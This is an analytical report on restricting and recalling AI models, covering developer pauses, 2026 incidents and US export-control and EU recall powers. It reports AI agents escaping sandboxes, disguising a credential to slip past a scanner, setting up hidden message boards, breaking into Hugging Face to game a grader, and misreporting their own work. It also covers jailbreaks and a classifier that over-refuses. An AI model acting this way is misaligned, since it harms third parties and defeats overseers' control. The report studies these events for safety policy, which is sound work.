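The weak point in this estimate is the assumption that the restriction would remove 80 percent of the expected harm. Cutting off an agent's internet connection greatly reduces the risk of attacks on other companies but does not prevent bad medical advice, and nobody knows which restriction fits a hidden fault. If the restriction removed only 10 percent of the expected harm, it would avoid about $31 million in harm after a clean audit but cost $50 million. When the fault is unknown, restrictions that limit many kinds of harm make more sense, such as allowing fewer users or requiring a person's approval before each important action.

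### From blocked accounts to shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five kinds of restriction that a developer can impose after release, as long as it controls access to the model. The restrictions differ in how much power they remove, how much risk they leave and how easily the developer can reverse them.

| Restriction | Power removed | Risk left | Reversibility |
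|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Access for certain people, or for everyone outside an approved list | Faults in the model itself; misuse by approved users; banned users with new accounts | Easy, since the developer can restore accounts |
| Limits on rate | Speed and scale, such as the number of answers per hour | Harm that takes only one answer or action; users who spread work over many accounts | Easy |
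| Limits on functions | Tools, certain outputs, or how much text the model can consider at once | The ability remains in the weights, and people may get round a filter | Easy for the developer, but customers' products may break in the meantime |
| Limits on uses | Particular applications, such as high-stakes decisions | Users who ignore the rule and avoid detection | Slower if customers have to change contracts or products |
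| Shutdown | Everything the model does on machines the developer controls | Stolen or released copies; harm to customers who had come to depend on it | Possible while the developer keeps the weights, but not after it destroys them |

O'Brien and colleagues use an invented case to show how to combine these. A company lets its customers send a model many more prompts per hour. Programs that run the model as an agent used to stall several minutes into each hour, and now they work without interruption. Soon, people use such agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government, and a network of agents steals trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. Over several months it identifies the attackers and adds other safeguards, then lifts the limit again.

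The company in this story created the danger by changing how fast people could use the model, without changing its weights. It could also reduce the danger without explaining anything about the model. The approved list matters because some customers could be harmed if their service stopped. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to put the right to restrict a model into their contracts and to arrange fallback systems before an incident. Otherwise, a restriction that takes minutes to impose could disrupt a hospital or a power company.

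Monitoring is milder than any of these restrictions because it leaves the system's power in place, with the aim of catching problems early enough for a later restriction to work. At OpenAI, detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the extra cost at roughly 20 percent of the cost of the computing being monitored, though this varies widely. If running the model in the worked case took $200 million of computing a month, monitoring all of it would cost $40 million. After a clean audit, monitoring would have to prevent about 13 percent of the expected harm to cover that cost.

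OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its new monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was an easy test, because the engineers knew what they had missed. An incident in September is better evidence. A model in training used a misconfigured network service to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

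None of this works for a model whose weights anyone can download. O'Brien and colleagues call restrictions on such models largely unenforceable, since each user runs a separate copy. The developer can't restrict those copies after a later flag or incident, so it needs a stronger case for releasing the weights than for offering the same model through its own service. If it releases the model only through that service, it can still use every option in the table.

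OpenAI decided in September 2026 that Astra met its Critical threshold for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company chose to release the model with stronger safeguards rather than withhold it.

### When an incident has an innocent explanation

An incident can be much harder to interpret than an audit result, because nobody has measured how often trustworthy models do the same thing. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, explored this problem in a 2024 post that asked whether developers would slow down or withdraw a model if they caught it trying to escape.

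In Shlegeris's thought experiment, a company that uses AI for almost all its intellectual work catches a copy of its model trying to hack the data centre to steal its own weights, and the logs leave no doubt. Shlegeris thought that even this might not be enough to make the company stop. Colleagues could reply that AI systems do strange things all the time, that the model might be imitating stories about rogue AI from its training data, or that competitors would carry on anyway. He admitted that the event would alarm him partly because he already considered such scheming plausible.

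Two people can reason correctly from the same logs and still disagree about whether to switch a model off. Suppose the logs show an escape attempt that is 100 times as likely from a defective model as from a sound one, and the rule is to switch the model off if the chance of a serious defect reaches 1 percent. Someone who had put that chance at one in 200 should now put it at 33 percent and switch the model off. Someone who had put it at one in 20,000 should now put it at 0.5 percent, which is still below the threshold.

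The threshold for withdrawal also depends on the model's value. If the model does nearly all of a company's work, B may be $20 billion a month instead of $1 billion. With L unchanged, the threshold rises to 20 percent, and a 9 percent chance of a defect no longer justifies withdrawal. A model that useful could probably do more harm as well, which would lower the threshold again. But the company would lose the benefit as soon as it withdrew the model, while much of the harm from keeping it would fall on others.

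Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* describes stopping use of the model as the simplest response to an escape attempt, and acknowledges that this could seem an absurdly weak demand on a developer. Redwood's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* plans for developers who knowingly keep using a model that schemes against them.

The events of 2026 proved Shlegeris only partly right. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI immediately paused some frontier research work and later stopped reward-based training for two weeks on its newest models intended for deployment. It also deactivated the main model involved. It accepted what it called great cost and delays to its research, so evidence of misbehaviour can slow a developer down. But OpenAI treated the problem as one it could fix, and resumed work as new safeguards became ready.

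Earlier and more ambiguous incidents fit his prediction better. In September, OpenAI disclosed six incidents it had not previously reported, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. In October 2025, a model that couldn't find a source for an answer uploaded a file to a public hosting service and tried to cite it. In April 2026, agents that were supposed to use only local files had trouble sharing them, so one agent put them on the public internet and sent the others a link. Both are easy to see as clumsy attempts to finish a task, which would be a much less convincing explanation for an attack on a real company.

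Shlegeris's prediction about a clear escape attempt by an indispensable model remains untested. The agents in both kinds of incident broke rules to complete their tasks, and nobody has shown that they were trying to gain lasting control over their own future. The models of 2026 also don't do nearly all of a company's intellectual work.

Ambiguous incidents can add up. Suppose each is only 10 percent more likely from a defective model than from a sound one. One incident barely changes the odds of a defect, but eight independent ones multiply them by 1.1⁸, or about 2.1, which is enough to push the $1 billion model over the 1 percent line. A company that dismisses each incident separately will miss this combined effect. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general said there had been 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Even if that count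 is right, 80 incidents with a common cause are much weaker evidence than 80 independent ones, and the calculation also has to include the long periods in which nothing went wrong.

Developers can avoid part of this argument by agreeing in advance what will trigger a restriction and who can order it, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend. OpenAI now has such a rule for its most serious alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

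The rule fits the numbers well because a short pause costs little. In the worked case, an hour without the model costs about $1.4 million. If the full $100 billion of harm could happen within that hour, a pause that prevents it is worthwhile even when the chance of harm is only about one in 70,000. Staff need to agree only on whether they can rule out a serious breach, even if they disagree about whether the model is scheming. But the rule pauses only a single activity and doesn't specify how many such alerts should lead to withdrawing all of the model's access.

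## How have developers decided to restrict their own models?

In 2026 OpenAI decided at least six times to restrict its own models. It withdrew one model from its staff, halted training twice, paused part of the work on GPT-6 Astra, withheld some functions when it released Astra, and shelved the launch of Astra's successor. It explained most of these decisions in its posts, so outsiders can compare what it knew with what it did.

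### A model that kept trying

In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when some of the company's staff used the model.

They had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to report its results only on Slack. The contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, but the model's sandbox blocked access to it. Earlier models had given up at that point. This one spent an hour looking for a hole in the sandbox, found one and published its training method on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several record-setting entries used it.

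In another task, a security scanner stopped the model from using a login credential. The model disguised the credential so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it, and openly described what it was doing. OpenAI concluded that it could not judge such a model one action at a time, because each step might look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it until the user has reviewed it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then gave staff limited access again and reported no serious circumvention in the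 following weeks.

This evidence is fairly thin. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the replays. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, but it did no damage because it timed out. If OpenAI rated severity by actual rather than potential harm, the result looks better than it should. But limited access under a monitor doesn't require evidence as strong as a public release would.

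OpenAI published this account on 20 July. On the same day, it found out that its agents had probably broken into another company.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The events that led to the break-in there began two months earlier, with training tasks that agents could not complete.

In May, an agent that couldn't reach a file from its sandbox left a note asking other agents for it. The note was in a shared service that OpenAI used to supply software packages. Other agents found it and added their own notes, and the service gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet without permission. OpenAI's technical report says that an internal team noticed both kinds of activity around that time.

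On 26 June, agents in a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Staff investigated and linked the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. By 4 July the agents were so active that the service went down. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it had found. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for this response did not know that the message board existed or how significant it was.

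The repair held for about a day before agents found another way to the internet on 8 July and built a new message board. One of them took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Between 10 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data. They then gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's network.

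Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. A security alert led OpenAI to its own agents on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI linked them to the break-in and told Hugging Face. It told the public on 21 July.

The agents did all this to score well on a test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already cheated to get the answer they were supposed to submit. But some had read online that the grader also checked how an agent found its answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face, hoping to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

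Some agents called the activity unethical and left instead of joining in. One had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but it took another agent's "GO" on the message board as authorisation and went ahead.

An unreleased research model, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, caused most of the damage. OpenAI says it was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part. OpenAI found a likely cause in its training records. During a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1, agents increasingly probed their surroundings and contacted one another without permission, and the training reinforced some of the probing. As with the goblins, the records suggest where the behavior came from but don't show how it works inside the network.

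The test setting also mattered. OpenAI runs such tests with fewer safeguards to measure the most a model can do, and it had not applied its chain-of-thought monitors to these tests. It later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

The best opportunity to prevent the break-in was on 27 June. The staff who responded knew that agents were scanning the network and using an unauthorized channel. They could have stopped that one test without understanding the model, but they may have thought hacking was normal in a hacking test. A week later, OpenAI treated the outage as a fault in the package service. It repaired the service and resumed running the same kind of agents, which found new flaws.

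OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals. It says it is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

### Two weeks without training

After discovering the incident, OpenAI paused all work in its research clusters in which a frontier model could run code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the paused workloads one by one to decide which could resume. It also quarantined Internal Model 1's weights.

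OpenAI's two-week pause in reward-based training covered the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI said in August that it would first run smaller training experiments to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on 28 August. In the post announcing this, an account of how it prepared Astra for release, OpenAI said that new safety and security requirements were in place by then, but gave no results from the smaller experiments.

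The new requirements include stronger isolation for any work that runs model-written code. OpenAI must also monitor all training and tests in which a model at Sol's level or above uses tools, which closes the gap that left ExploitGym unmonitored.

METR and Redwood published their report on the incident on 26 August, two days before the large run restarted. They had investigated the agents' actions during one week in July, so their report could not show whether the new controls would work.

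OpenAI's second reason to slow down was Astra, which had taken no part in the attack. According to Fortune (2026), the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent.

### Releasing a model at the Critical level

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

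OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI therefore acted on suspicion, as a developer should if it bears the burden of proof. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

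Further tests confirmed the suspicion. Astra scored perfectly on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

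It still decided to release the model, because it thought its safeguards were now good enough against both malicious users and the model's own misconduct. For example, Astra refused 91.5 percent of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, whereas Sol had refused 59 percent.

A refusal rate of 91.5 percent would not be enough on its own. If ten different tricks each had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is

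1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59 percent

Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker also has to get past filters outside the model and keep OpenAI from detecting the account. The case for release therefore depends heavily on these other safeguards. OpenAI added a monitor that stops Astra when it appears to be doing something unauthorised, and warned customers that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

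OpenAI also held back Astra's most advanced hacking functions from ordinary customers. According to Fortune (2026), the first users to get them included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity. OpenAI declined to name the companies. It said it would give more defenders access once it was confident that Astra could help them while reducing the potential for misuse, but it did not say what evidence it would need.

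This restriction took away much less of Astra's usefulness than withholding the whole model would have. But it works only as long as nobody gets past the filters or steals the weights.

Astra went on sale on 3 September. OpenAI concedes in its launch material that the model still sometimes tries to evade human oversight, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic with a model*.

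### The September pause

The next incident did far less harm than the attack on Hugging Face but led to a broader pause. An agent in a training run was supposed to identify a person from clues, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network controls and used it to reach a public chatbot. It tested the connection with a question about France and, after getting an answer, sent 18 more questions, some of them asking for other ways to reach the web.

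Press reports give different dates for the start of OpenAI's training pause. NDTV gives 2 September, but Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes at length from OpenAI's own report, which gives 20 September. OpenAI later said it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which fits only 20 September.

OpenAI's monitors worked, but its procedure for stopping the run failed. The run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. That delay was about five times the 30 minutes OpenAI allows for its most serious alerts, though Business Standard doesn't report whether that rule applied here.

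OpenAI's safety case for this training assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. In this incident, the model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It decided to resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and having its systems attacked again to look for others.

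OpenAI also abandoned the model that had escaped. The reward signal had already correctly penalised this behaviour, so OpenAI could not solve the problem by fixing the signal, as it had with the goblins.

OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing another set of incidents (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press). Over the summer, its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites, and in one case had posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. These disclosures may have added to the pressure on OpenAI, but its own report gives the escape on 20 September as the reason for the pause.

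### Back to training, without the internet

To meet its second condition, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its training environments. After the Hugging Face incident, it had already cut many of the connections a model might use to reach the internet, but had kept some for services such as logging and identity checks. The agents found flaws in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They also escaped from sandboxes and found ways to send messages between supposedly isolated environments.

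OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced Model Training After Security Overhaul* reports that, according to OpenAI, the exercise revealed no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This does not rule out routes that take more effort to exploit, or that the monitors would notice only after an agent had used them.

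OpenAI appears to have drawn the same conclusion, because it now trains its frontier models without access to the live internet. The models still use browsers and other tools, but on stored web pages. This is a sensible response to the red-team results. If almost every connection has a flaw, removing connections is more reliable than repairing them one at a time. It also disrupts development less than stopping training would, since OpenAI says that training and most tests don't need the live internet.

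OpenAI says it will keep this restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company has not described those safeguards. OpenAI announced the new arrangement on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed, so nobody outside the company could comment on the evidence before the decision.

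### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Astra was not the model that had escaped eight days earlier, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more deceptive behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In internal tests, the new model sometimes went beyond what it had permission to do without checking with the user, and sometimes misreported what it had done. However, it was less inclined to slack off when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision to shelve the release as a trade-off and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Persistence makes an agent useful, but it had also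 led the long-horizon model to break out of its sandbox.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes tries to evade oversight, but shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, for similar faults. One difference is that GPT-6 Astra had stayed within its limits much better than Sol, the model it replaced, while GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor. Another is that OpenAI's customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, so they missed out only on the new model's improvements.

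Neither Rai nor Mint gives any scores from these tests or mentions a date for a new attempt.

### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It later resumed most of this work. In February, according to Axios, Anthropic had weakened its earlier promise to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control over it. It therefore paused without a firm promise to do so, after incidents of its own, but a promise would give outsiders something to hold it to next time.

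In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. At the same time, he suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

### Audits came afterwards

The table compares OpenAI's six decisions.

| Decision | Trigger | Evidence | Restriction | Duration | Outside check | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model | Escaped its sandbox | Records of staff use | No internal access | Not published | None reported | Safeguards catch past failures in replays |
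| Training after Hugging Face | Attack on another company | Logs, messages and chains of thought | Reward-based training of newest models; largest run | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August | CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood examined the incident | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| Astra in development | Possible Critical hacking ability | Internal tests and expert assessments | Work below the new security standard | Varied by workload | Outside capability tests planned | Each workload meets the standard |
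| Astra's release | Confirmed Critical ability | Further tests | Advanced hacking functions for a few testers only | Open-ended | AISI and Apollo tested the model | OpenAI is confident that benefits to defenders outweigh misuse |
| September pause | Agent reached the internet | Monitor alert and logs | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Up to 11 days; live internet still off in training | None of the fixes verified as of 22 October | Gap closed and new attacks on the system tried |
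| GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeded its permissions and misreported its work | Internal alignment tests | No public release | Open-ended | None reported | Meet OpenAI's bar for release |

None of these restrictions began with an outside audit. OpenAI learned of the problems from staff who used the model, its security alerts and its own tests. After working with four companies in February and March, METR warned that their agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments. The events of July came close to that description, but OpenAI's posts don't cite the warning as a reason for any restriction.

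OpenAI acted because of a model's behavior in four of the six cases, and because of the model's capabilities in the two involving GPT-6 Astra. It never restricted a model just because nobody could explain how it worked. But opacity did affect what happened next. OpenAI would have had less reason to abandon the September model if it had been able to find and remove whatever led the model to ignore its penalties.

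Outsiders have mostly checked OpenAI's account of what went wrong, not its repairs. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings about the Hugging Face incident. On 22 October, METR and Redwood said their pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

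That vulnerability is directly relevant to OpenAI's safety case for training, which assumed that monitors would notice a successful escape. The September incident supports that assumption in one case, but an agent that could hide its actions might not have set off an alert. METR has proposed a further assessment of OpenAI's monitors, which would be a good opportunity to test the repair if the two organisations can agree on its scope.

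## When can a government restrict a model or order it off the market?

OpenAI decided for itself when its models were safe enough to train or sell again. A government with the right legal power can overrule a developer that disagrees with it about whether a model is safe enough. In June 2026 the US government overruled Anthropic using export controls, which mostly govern the goods and technology that American companies send abroad.

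### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend software.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The licence requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign staff.

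Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including users the order did not target. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick first dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, on 26 June, for a list of approved organisations. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after switching it off.

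### What Amazon's researchers found

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic called the flaws found this way minor and previously known.

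Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the controls ended, adds that in one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the recall did almost nothing to stop this particular misuse, since anyone could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale.

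The government has published much less. Lutnick's letter gave no reasons. The fullest account of the official position comes from David Sacks, who had by then left his post as the White House's AI adviser. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that it turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused.

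Anthropic's evidence is more detailed, but it comes from the company that wanted its product back on the market. The tests show that other models could do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, but the government may have been asking a broader question. The tests can't show what else the same technique might have unlocked, though Anthropic says it exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. Staff at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but Anthropic is the only public source for this.

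The secrecy also made it hard to rule out a political motive. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department could have ended the speculation by publishing what the threat was, what steps would remove it and how likely other models were to have the same weakness.

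### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China.

Exporting normally means sending something abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore depends on the claims that the models are controlled technology and that letting somebody use one "releases" it.

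Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second claim a considerable stretch. A customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The order also cited a regulation about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from all countries.

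The government's best reply is probably that a rival can distill a model by asking it an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained of foreign laboratories doing this. But the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs, even though people can, with difficulty, work backwards from them to the source code.

Another argument is that some answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That might justify banning those answers. It would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't block them, and the two sides disagreed about whether the filters could.

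Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, considered the legal authority plausible. He also noted that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover them. The order's legal basis is strongest for foreign employees who handle the weights directly, but they may include the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

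A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, so the courts may never decide whether they were lawful.

### How much evidence is enough?

Anthropic obeyed, but objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range. Testers from the US and British governments, private organisations and Anthropic had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. But every safeguard in the industry has some narrow jailbreak, so recalling every model with one would, in Anthropic's view, stop practically all new releases.

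A good argument against using narrow jailbreaks as the test is that every model would fail it, so the results wouldn't help anyone tell which models are dangerous.

That argument is weaker against a short pause. Only the safeguards kept Fable 5's customers from using the abilities of Mythos 5, and on 12 June nobody could be sure that the flaw Amazon had found in them was minor. If a government waits for proof that such a flaw is serious, an attack may happen before it acts.

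If customers of the model worth $1 billion a month can fall back on an older model that gives them 90 percent of the benefit, each day without the new model costs about $3.3 million. A three-day pause while officials check a report therefore costs $10 million. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the jailbreak would otherwise lead to $10 billion of harm in those three days, the pause prevents an expected $10 million of harm and breaks even. If officials then find that older models can do the same thing, and the chance drops to one in 20,000, another three days would still cost $10 million but would prevent only an expected $500,000 of harm.

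Thin evidence can justify switching a model off for a few days but may not justify keeping it off for a third week. Lutnick's order applied until further notice, and nobody outside the talks knows what the government learned between 12 and 30 June that led it to change its decision.

Anthropic has since proposed a way to grade jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The grade depends on how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on what it adds to existing tools, though perhaps not on ease of use, since it was so simple. A government could cite a scale like this when it restricts a model. But the companies drafting it have an interest in how serious a jailbreak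 must be to justify a restriction, so a government would be unwise to adopt their version unchanged.

### The terms of return

To get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding work more often than before. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the restored model worse at coding and unwilling to answer basic biology questions.

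The government can point out that Anthropic reportedly refused to make a fix when asked, then produced this one within three weeks of an order. Anthropic can answer that the fix blocks something Haiku could do anyway, and that its customers now get more refusals as a result.

Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on procedures for future releases. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Under such an arrangement, a developer that wants to stay on the market has to maintain a good relationship with the department, regardless of what export law requires.

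On 26 June, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 partly return, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners at the White House's request, without any order. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become the long-term default. An executive order that President Trump signed in June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government up to 30 days with a new model. After what had happened to Fable 5, a developer might reasonably have wondered whether it was free to refuse a request.

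### The European power to recall

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission will usually first use its powers under Articles 91 and 92 to demand documents and test the model. Its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before asking for anything. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case.

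Article 93 of the EU AI Act sets a stricter condition for requesting steps to reduce a risk than for the more severe measure of restricting or recalling a model. The Commission may request risk-reducing steps only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk across the EU. A request for a restriction or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". But EU law also requires the Commission's measures to be proportionate, so it would find a recall hard to defend in court if a smaller step would have been enough.

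A provider that ignores a request faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, far more than the penalties in Illinois. But if a model's European sales made up a tenth of that company's turnover, the maximum fine would equal less than four months of those sales. The company could pay the fine and keep selling the model until the Commission fined it again.

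Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. Anthropic had no comparable protections on 12 June.

By December, four months after these powers took effect, there appears to have been no public case of the Commission restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model under Article 93, or fining a provider under Article 101. The US government was the only one that had switched off a frontier model for European customers.

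### California goes to court

California has no comparable power to order a model off the market, so its attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked a judge to act. On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents.

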